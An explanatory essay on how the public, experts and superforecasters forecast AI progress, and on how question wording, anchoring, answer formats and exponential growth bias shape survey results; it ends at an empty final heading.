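| Forecast of the best FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | Value | Shortfall from 41% |
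|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 22 points |
| LEAP public median | 27% | 14 points |
| LEAP expert median | 31% | 10 points |
| Straight-line trend | 34% | 7 points |

The public's forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change but less accurate than one that extended the past trend. In effect, the public expected progress to continue at about half its previous speed, but progress sped up.

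### A crowd that follows AI closely

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, covers the same period but drew people who know more about the subject. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted a range of results for the end of the year. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. The respondents were therefore not laypeople, and they were unusual even among people who work on AI, since half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

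| Result at end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
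| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The later values reflect results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added a few weeks after the survey opened.

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. Two were too low, by 13 and 20 points, and one was 7 points too high. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it comes from one model on five of the test's seven tasks.

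On FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% with about a year to go, while LEAP's public predicted 27% with perhaps half that time left. Some of the difference may come from the information the surveys provided. AI Digest eventually showed o3's score of 24%, while LEAP showed only 19%, the best score from Epoch AI's own tests. But much of it probably reflects who took part. One year of results isn't enough to tell whether following AI closely helps people forecast it, or whether a group that expects rapid progress did well because progress was rapid that year.

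Even this group's revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey used an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure given in the survey. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains at most about two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

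These respondents also overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. As in the XPT, the direction of the error depended on the subject.

### When the public expected human-level AI sooner

In some surveys, the public has expected faster progress than experts. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans when machines would be better than the median human at almost every economically relevant task. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028 and 70% by 2038. AI researchers in a 2016 survey had given a 50% chance by 2061. In a survey by Toby Walsh, non-experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2039, and AI experts gave the same chance by 2061.

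Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they show that the public hasn't always expected slower progress than experts. This could be because of the definitions, the people surveyed or the type of question.

Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about machines that beat the median human at almost all relevant tasks, while researchers in the 2016 survey forecast when machines would beat all humans at all tasks. The first milestone is easier, so people should expect it sooner, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain such a large gap between the public and researchers. They also cited a 2017 pilot survey in which Mechanical Turk workers gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027. The pilot defined human-level AI as having the intelligence of an average human, which is no stricter than the main survey's definition. It therefore shows that early dates don't depend on one wording, but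 not that the public would give early dates for the researchers' harder milestone.

Walsh's results are better evidence on this point because he compared experts and non-experts within one study, and the two groups still disagreed by 22 years. Different definitions may therefore have widened the gap in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison, but there would probably have been a gap without them.

Walsh's non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, who might be more excited about the technology than most people. That can't be the whole explanation for their early forecasts, because Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the general public and got even earlier dates. Within the public sample, people with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious, giving a 50% chance by 2028, but their forecasts were still much closer to those of the rest of the public than to those of AI researchers.

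A more recent survey in Sweden found almost the opposite. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and about a quarter took part. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. The American survey was done in a different year and used a different definition, and the Swedish definition explicitly includes robots, so we can't attribute the contrast to differences between the respondents alone.

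The Swedish survey asked whether each development would happen at all, and asked for a date only if the respondent said yes. Yes-or-no answers hide a lot of uncertainty. If everyone believed there was a 45% chance of human-level AI, they might all answer no, and the results would suggest that nobody expected it. The American survey asked for probabilities, which can overstate what people expect. People who have no idea may answer close to 50%, and if the question is about the next ten years, this makes it look as if they expect human-level AI within a decade.

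The Swedish answers also suggest that many people don't have one consistent timeline in mind. More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines to match humans at every job (28.4%). Some might believe that a superintelligence could be bad at physical work. But it seems at least as likely that people reacted to each scenario separately, without checking whether their answers were compatible.

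LEAP provides the clearest evidence about question type, because the same people answered questions with different definitions. The public forecast lower benchmark scores than experts did, but gave slightly more weight to a scenario of rapid overall progress by 2030 (26% compared with 23%). The scenario question also had problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers, according to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

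A 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues asked about similar scenarios. The financial writer Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the survey's 401 public respondents gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress than its 38 superforecasters did. The AI experts also leaned towards rapid progress, so the public was closer to them than the superforecasters were. In the older surveys, by contrast, the public expected human-level AI long before experts did.

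Asking for a date instead of a score doesn't seem to make the public more optimistic. When LEAP asked what year AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon or win on ForecastBench, the public gave later dates than either of the other groups. But it gave the earliest median, 2031, for when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Perhaps people expect more from AI when they can picture the outcome than when they are asked about an unfamiliar test. That can't be the full explanation, since the public gave AI only a 22% chance of becoming as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, compared with the experts' 32%.

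The date by which a person expects human-level AI is a poor predictor of how accurately they'll forecast the next year. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected it by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

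## How the wording and format of a question move the answer

Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from how the questions are asked. When researchers change the wording or the units, similar people can give answers that differ by decades, or by a factor of several hundred thousand. The best-known reason is anchoring, in which a number or option shown in the question pulls answers toward it.

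### Anchoring

In the classic experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked participants to estimate the percentage. Those who got 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, while those who got 65 gave 45%. A 55-point difference between irrelevant numbers therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, more than a third as much. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

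Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it until it seems plausible. If anything from 25% to 45% seems plausible, someone who starts at 10% will stop near the bottom of that range, and someone who starts at 65% will stop near the top.

In the 1990s, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that a number in a question affects what people remember. To decide whether the answer could be, say, 65%, people look for facts that support 65%, and those facts are still in mind when they make an estimate. In one of their experiments, people judged whether the average car in Germany cost more or less than a certain price. A high price made them quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes, and a low price made them quicker to recognise cheap ones.

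Extra effort should reduce anchoring if people adjust too little from the starting number, but it won't help much if they recall one-sided evidence, unless they deliberately look for reasons why the number might be wrong. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring in the wheel experiment, which fits the second explanation better. Insufficient adjustment has more support where people supply the starting number themselves, for example when they start from 100°C to estimate the boiling point of water on Everest.

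The numbers in AI surveys are usually more relevant than the arbitrary ones from the wheel in the classic anchoring experiment. When LEAP told respondents that the best FrontierMath score was 19%, those who stayed fairly close to 19% could have been anchoring or making reasonable use of evidence. A survey could separate the two by showing everyone the same two true figures, such as the latest score and the score a year earlier, and randomly varying which one appears next to the answer box. Since everyone would have the same information, any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts would come from the position of the numbers.

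### Percentages and odds

The largest format effect in surveys about AI comes from the public survey that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, 2025). For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

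The format also changes who appears to be worried. When asked for a percentage, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction, experts gave 6%, and the graduates were close to the experts. But the graduates' answer in odds was 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. The institute compared the two formats only with the public, so nobody knows how far the other groups' answers would have dropped.

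The odds format might produce lower numbers for several reasons. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning it literally. With "1 in X", adding a zero to X makes the answer ten times smaller. Careless mistakes could also raise the percentages, because an estimate near zero has much more room to go up than down. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a model in which random error alone makes people overstate small probabilities.

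According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "1 in 20" as more likely than "5%". A respondent who wants to convey that a risk is remote might therefore give a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X" than as a percentage, though the finding is about how people read probabilities, not how they produce them.

The examples could also explain the drop. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the figure for becoming president, which may have served as an anchor. The two surveys changed the format and the examples together, leaving half of the necessary design empty:

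| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 5% | not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

To separate the causes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to all four versions in the same survey. If people who saw the examples and answered in percent also gave something like 1 in 15 million, the examples would be responsible. If their answer stayed near 5% and people who answered in odds without examples gave tiny numbers, the odds format would be responsible. Both might contribute, or the drop might occur only when the two are combined. Asking everyone at the same time would also rule out that people changed their minds between surveys. A further version should replace lightning and the presidency with more common risks, because the choice of examples could matter as much as their presence.

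*Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) reports three experiments on unlikely hazards that used nearly this design. The experiments varied the response scale, using formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and whether people saw the probabilities of other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and seeing other risks didn't weaken that effect, but it did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both the format and the examples therefore probably lowered the graduates' answers, although these experiments don't show how much of the 750,000-fold difference each one explains.

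The institute made the problem a research priority. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It also suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. That is easier than producing a number from nothing, but the wheel experiment also began with a comparison, so the familiar risk could become an anchor. In a September 2024 interview, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

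The answer format matters less for questions about next year's benchmark scores, where most answers are far from zero. But some important AI results seemed very unlikely beforehand, such as the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. For such results, the difference between formats barely changes the Brier score. When an event happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.960 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998, although the first probability is 20 times the second.

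### Asking for a year or a probability

To learn when people expect AI to reach a milestone, researchers can give respondents years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is it by 2034?"), or give them probabilities and ask for years ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). A person whose beliefs were complete and consistent would describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at AI conferences, has asked some respondents how likely a milestone is by fixed years and others in what year it will reach fixed probabilities. Respondents given fixed years generally implied later arrival dates. The definition of the milestone mattered even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for automating every occupation, the 50%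 date was 2116. A LEAP researcher has said that whether the two milestones are equivalent is open to dispute, even though occupations consist of tasks.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the task and occupation questions. Earlier summaries showed only the answers to the task question, so their headline date came from the wording that gives earlier dates. The combined date still depends on how much weight each wording gets, and it doesn't show which set of answers better reflects what researchers believe.

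Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats with the public as well. In May 2024, they asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Each respondent answered in one of the two formats. The question is not about capability and may never have an agreed answer, but it does allow a comparison between formats. These were the median answers:

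| Question | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it already exists (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2075 | 2100 |

Answers in the two formats differ most for the end of the century. Asked for the probability by 2100, researchers gave 70% and the public gave 60%. Asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%, researchers gave 2100 and the public gave 2075.

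Part of the reason is that respondents had to name a year and couldn't answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues separately asked how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, the public's median answer was 25%. At least half of the public therefore thought the chance of it ever happening was 75% or less, so no year would have been a correct answer to the 90% question for them.

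The public's probabilities were also higher at the start in the fixed-year format. A straight line between 5% in 2024 and 30% in 2034 gives 20% by 2030, compared with 10% in the other format. The fixed-year answers start higher and end lower, which could happen if people avoid both ends of the probability scale. The formats agreed better in the middle. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median date did not differ significantly between formats.

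A survey can avoid forcing an impossible answer by first asking whether the event will ever happen, or whether it will happen by a distant date, as LEAP does for artificial general intelligence. It could also ask the same person for a few probabilities and a few years, and point out any contradictions. This takes longer, but it can identify respondents who probably haven't settled on a forecast, such as someone who says both "60% by 2100" and "90% by 2075".

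### Fifty per cent, round numbers and impossible answers

A respondent who writes 50% may mean that an event is as likely as not, or may have no idea. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people gave 50% as their answer more often when they had to write a number in a blank than when they could see a printed scale.

Respondents who write 50% because they have no idea can badly distort a survey about an unlikely event. Suppose 70 out of 100 respondents think an AI milestone has a 10% chance, and the other 30 have no idea and write 50%. The average is 22%, but the median is still 10%. If 60 have no idea, the median rises to 50%, and the survey appears to show that the public considers the milestone as likely as not.

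The simplest way to clarify a 50% answer is to ask a follow-up question. The US Health and Retirement Study has asked people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to a certain age whether they meant that both outcomes were equally likely or that they were just unsure. A survey on AI progress could do the same and report the unsure group separately.

Ordinary rounding does much less harm, because the expected Brier score rises by the square of the error. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves an answer by at most 5 points, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected score, while writing 50% when one believes 10% adds 0.16. Rounding errors can also offset each other when answers are averaged. Respondents in the Health and Retirement Study often give round numbers, but their average stated chance of survival is very close to the life-table figure.

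People sometimes give quantile forecasts that contradict themselves. A person's 25% quantile can't be higher than their median, because an outcome is at least as likely to fall below a higher number as below a lower one. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In the quantile format, people entered the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below.

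Some respondents gave five numbers in descending order. They may have read "5%" as the chance that the outcome would be at least that high. Others gave numbers that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. Sorting the numbers into ascending order would fix the descending answers if that reading is correct, but it would make the bell-curve answers look sensible without recovering what the person believed. It's better for the questionnaire to detect the problem and repeat the question while the respondent is still there.

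### LEAP's outdated baseline

The 2% starting point in LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours later became 4.1%. The new figure is also uncertain, since Murphy and colleagues use the midpoint of the revised source study's range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

Correcting the baseline changes the meaning of existing forecasts. The median expert forecast of 18% for 2030 implied a ninefold increase to the person making it. Against the corrected baseline, the increase is slightly more than fourfold, as Murphy and colleagues describe it in their summary. The increase implied by the public's 10% forecast falls from fivefold to about two and a half times.

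What respondents would have said if they had seen 4.1% depends on how they arrived at their forecasts:

| If respondents had kept the same | Experts, 2030 | Public, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Final level | 18% | 10% |
| Increase in percentage points | 20% | 12% |
| Growth factor | 37% | 21% |

We can't tell from the published medians which row is right, and people probably reasoned in different ways. The experts' corrected forecast could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 37%, a range wider than the gap between the experts and the public in the original survey.

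Respondents were right to use this figure, unlike the number from the wheel of fortune. Even perfectly rational forecasters would have carried its error into their forecasts, so training people to resist anchors wouldn't have helped. AI Digest's outdated revenue figure caused the same kind of error. Organisers can reduce the damage by showing the range of estimates as well as the midpoint, and by asking people directly how much they expect a quantity to grow, so that the forecast is still usable if the starting figure is revised.

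### A predicted vote is not a probability

LEAP's question about overall AI progress had a different flaw. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The original report presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

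titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains why the two are different. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has probability p, that a share a of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that a share b will choose it even if it doesn't. The share the respondent should expect is

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If p is 23%, a is 85% and b is 20%, the expected share is 35%. That is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which titotal says applied here. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid, and the share choosing it will then be 20%. Neither answer equals the person's own 23% estimate.

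A researcher can't infer how likely a respondent thinks rapid progress is from the share they predict without knowing a and b. An answer of 23% implies a 23% chance of rapid progress if the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. With the values above, it implies a chance of only about 5%. If a is 70% and b is 5%, it implies 28%. The public predicted a 26% share for rapid progress and the experts predicted 23%, but the public may just have expected more disagreement on the panel and may not have considered rapid progress more likely than the experts did.

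Respondents may also have misread the question. The text ran to three and a half pages and didn't repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster has said he misread it, and titotal suspects many others did too, especially among the public. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded a different question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misinterpreted it.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because they will provide a definite result for scoring the forecasts, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Karger also argued that asking people what their peers will conclude is useful because it draws out information even from someone whose own view is fixed.

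By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had revised the report, which now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its public announcement. The report's new sentence describes the question accurately but doesn't give the experts' probability of rapid progress. titotal recommends asking for that probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel's votes, which researchers can score. Karger replied that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the results.

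The scenarios may also have anchored people's answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw* argues that this is too much progress for the lowest option and could have made faster progress seem more normal. A LEAP researcher replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

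Settling this argument would take an experiment rather than a debate about how ambitious the slow scenario is. Half of the respondents would see an additional scenario in which AI hardly improves at all. If they expected fewer votes for "rapid" than the other half did, the original set of options had pushed answers up. The LEAP researcher said the panel was including tests of question wording and format, with results to follow.

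### Dividing probability among ranges

Some formats can make answers more accurate, including one that addresses the overly narrow intervals non-experts give when they state a low and a high value. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, split all the possible outcomes into ranges, asked people how likely each one was, and calculated an interval from the answers. They called this method SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates).

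For example, a respondent might divide their probability for the best score on a future AI test like this:

| Best score | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 10% |

There is a 40% chance of a score below 40% and a 75% chance of one below 60%. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median is about 46%, and the 25% and 75% quantiles are about 31% and 60%. The respondent doesn't need to understand what a quantile is, and the calculated quantiles can't be in the wrong order.

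In one of the studies, in which people forecast temperatures, the 90% intervals they stated directly contained the answer only about 30% of the time. The 90% intervals calculated from SPIES contained it about 74% of the time. The format probably helps by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. People who had used SPIES also gave better intervals when they went back to stating them directly.

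Dividing probability among ranges doesn't always help. In Rothschild's study, the intervals from people who did so contained the correct answer no more often than those from people who stated two limits. But his ranges were arranged around each person's own best guess, while SPIES covers every possible outcome. That difference could explain his result if the benefit comes from making people consider outcomes they would otherwise neglect. Intervals can also be too wide, as they were in four of the five formats that Leemann and colleagues tested.

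The choice of ranges can also anchor answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people tend to start from equal probabilities for all the options they see and adjust too little. Someone with no idea about a test score might give 20% to each of the five ranges in the table, for a median of 50%. With ranges of 0–10%, 10–20%, 20–30%, 30–40% and above 40%, the same approach would give a median of 25%. A survey about AI should therefore randomly assign respondents to at least two sets of ranges before treating the results as people's beliefs.

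Asking for quantiles identifies good forecasters better than asking people to divide probability among ranges. Zhu and colleagues had people answer the same questions in both formats, in surveys at the beginning and end of their study. The correlation between people's accuracy in the two surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with ranges. Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy with quantiles, but 17% with ranges. The formats used different scoring rules, which may explain part of this gap. In the researchers' simulations, the score for ranges hardly separated good forecasters from bad ones when the outcome was unsurprising. When the outcome was surprising, a poor forecaster who had put all their probability on an extreme range could get a perfect score by luck.

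## How people extend a trend, and why fast growth is underestimated

Even a well-worded question leaves respondents to decide how a past trend will continue. Suppose a figure rises from 100 to 200 in a year. Someone who continues it in a straight line adds 100 each year and expects 300 next year and 400 the year after. Someone who assumes a constant growth rate expects it to double each year, to 400 and then 800. A more cautious person might expect the growth to fade, adding only 50 and then 25 to reach 250 and 275. Psychologists call this habit trend damping.

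If the figure doubles every year, the straight line and the damped forecast are both too low, and they fall further behind each year. Underestimating growth in this way is common and is called exponential growth bias. The experiments on it concern number puzzles, savings and epidemics, but METR's time horizons have also grown by repeated doubling, so the same error would make forecasts of them too low.

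### Number series and savings

In an experiment W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published in 1975, participants saw an index rise from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and predicted its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so growth at that rate would bring the index to 22,026. Nine out of ten participants predicted less than half that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe such answers with a simple formula. If a quantity has been growing by a factor of eᵇ each year, people continue it as if the factor were

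α × e^(βb).

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α measures their general willingness to give large numbers and is usually 1 or slightly more. For most participants in 1975, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 treats growth of 172% a year as growth of 22% and forecasts about 400. With an α of 1.1, the forecast is about 650. A straight line that repeated the last increase would have reached 613, so people who expected some compounding did about as badly as if they had expected none.

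Seeing more data points doesn't help people extend an exponential trend. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch psychology students the same growth path as three, five or seven values. Students who saw three values made predictions about three times as high as those made by students who saw seven, and so closer to the truth. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the values are closer together. The students who saw fewer values gave larger numbers for every series, but they were no more sensitive to the growth rate. If the same effect applies to AI data, showing respondents every new model's score could produce lower forecasts than showing them one score per year.

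People forecast falling quantities much better than growing ones. In the 1977 study, 35 students in Utrecht continued series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after another five years. The median student took more than half of the exponent into account, and the best quarter were about right. A falling series shows its largest changes first and can't go below zero, so there's less room for error. Some AI trends can naturally be expressed as falling quantities, such as the price of completing a fixed piece of work.

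These students had 20 or 30 seconds per problem, which could explain some of their errors. For *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff gave 569 members of a nationally representative US panel a week to answer, paid them for accuracy and left them free to use calculators or ask friends. One question asked, in effect, what $100 would be worth after growing by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while someone who ignores compounding adds $10 each period and says $300. Levy and Tasoff assume that a person compounds a fraction a of the interest rate i and treats the rest as simple interest, so that they expect $1 to grow over T periods to

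(1 + ai)ᵀ + (1 − a)iT.

An a of 1 means a person extends the trend exactly right, and an a of 0 means they extend it as a straight line. About a third of the participants had an a of 0, and 96% were below 1. The median was about 0.6, which gives an answer of roughly $400.

Three quarters of the participants got growth over a single period exactly right. The older formula can't explain this, because it predicts that people underestimate growth even over one period. The difference may come from the task, since Levy and Tasoff told people the growth rate, while the students had to infer it from a series. Respondents to AI surveys are usually closer to the students' position, because they see the latest score or a few past ones.

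Age and education made no difference to the bias toward underestimating exponential growth, and access to calculators didn't eliminate it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish arithmetic problems, which a calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what exponential growth is. A calculator won't correct someone who believes that 20 periods at 10% means 200% growth, because they will enter the wrong calculation.

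The bias also shows up in household finances. Stango and Zinman (2009) analyzed US consumer surveys from 1977 and 1983 that described a loan and its monthly repayments and asked for the interest rate. They found that 98% of people underestimated it. People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and had lower net worth. Levy and Tasoff point out that respondents weren't paid for accurate answers and that the question took several steps of arithmetic, so it measured more than exponential growth bias. But they also found that, among people with similar incomes and education, those with less bias had saved more.

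### Doubling times, small steps and graphs

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three studies with American Mechanical Turk workers in March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, because their guesses followed a nearly straight line that was too high for the first three days and too low by the end. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people also underestimated growth in this way when predicting the disease's future path. The bias was greater in countries at a later stage of the outbreak, so longer experience of the epidemic had not eliminated it.

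In their third study, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of coronavirus cases and that it was doubling every three days. Some people then directly predicted the number about two weeks ahead, while others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Those who made intermediate guesses gave final estimates 173% higher. Wagenaar and Timmers report that going year by year made no difference in the earlier experiments, where people applied the same inadequate growth factor at every step. The smaller steps probably helped in the coronavirus study because they matched the stated doubling time, so people only had to keep doubling.

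Warnings alone seem to do little. *Grasping exponential growth* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which people who knew about exponential growth bias underestimated growth as much as those who didn't. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues partly corrected people's estimates with a three-sentence warning, but it included how fast cases were growing (doubling every three days), which may have helped more than the rest of the warning.

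Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested whether people forecast differently when the same growth is stated as a rate or as a doubling time. One group was told that cases in an imaginary country were growing by 9% a day, and the other that they were doubling about every eight days. The correct answer for day 30 was about 13,000 cases. The median answer was 5,000 in the growth-rate group and 15,000 in the doubling-time group, and the shares who answered too low were 65% and 41%. Adding 9% of the starting number each day would give about 3,600 cases, so the growth-rate group's median was fairly close to linear growth. The doubling-time group's median was close to four doublings, perhaps because many people rounded 30 days up to 32.

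Showing people a graph does not always help. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a chart of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, and it had no effect on their answers. A logarithmic axis might be more useful. Each equal step along it multiplies the value by the same factor, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 participants extended linear trends with little bias but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic axis reduced the error.

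Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. With logarithmic graphs, predictions were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and they were more accurate than those from ordinary graphs at 34%. At higher growth rates, predictions were most clearly worse with ordinary graphs whose axis extended to 10,000 cases, ten times the range the data needed, which made the early growth look flat. A chart of AI progress that includes both an old model and a far stronger recent one can make the early years look flat in the same way.

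However, Hutzler and colleagues had explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found that many people misread such graphs, and that the choice of axis changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred. They recommend that the media use ordinary axes. A survey meant to elicit accurate forecasts would probably do better to state the doubling time in words, and to add a logarithmic graph only with an explanation.

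Stating a doubling time in an AI survey suggests an answer to the main thing respondents need to predict, which is the growth rate. In the experiments, that rate was given as part of the problem. If survey organisers say that time horizons double every four months, most people may just apply that rate, and the survey will return the organisers' own forecast. Showing how long each of the last few doublings took would leave respondents more to decide.

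### When damping is sensible

Expecting growth to slow is a mistake only if the growth doesn't slow. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and Schonger and Sele note that most or all of the exponential processes they discuss face some limit of this kind. Over the long run, a logistic curve, which starts like exponential growth and then levels off, may describe them better. The growth of COVID-19 slowed early, and to imitate this, Hutzler and colleagues had their imaginary epidemics start with growth of 100% a day and slow to between 22% and 29% by day 30. Statistical forecasters often damp trends because growth may slow.

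The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that people damp trends because most trends they meet in life slow down. In their experiments, people damped steep trends and exaggerated shallow ones, as if pulling each towards a typical trend. The rival explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the last value and don't move far enough from it. Anchoring alone can't explain these results, because it would lead people to damp every trend.

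Expecting trends to slow works for most of them but can fail badly on one that doesn't. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster pace continued, and several of his forecasts were too low. His approach was reasonable given what he knew, and one such miss doesn't prove bias. Expecting a slowdown becomes a bias if people continue to do so after the evidence for it has gone.

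### What the time-horizon forecasts imply

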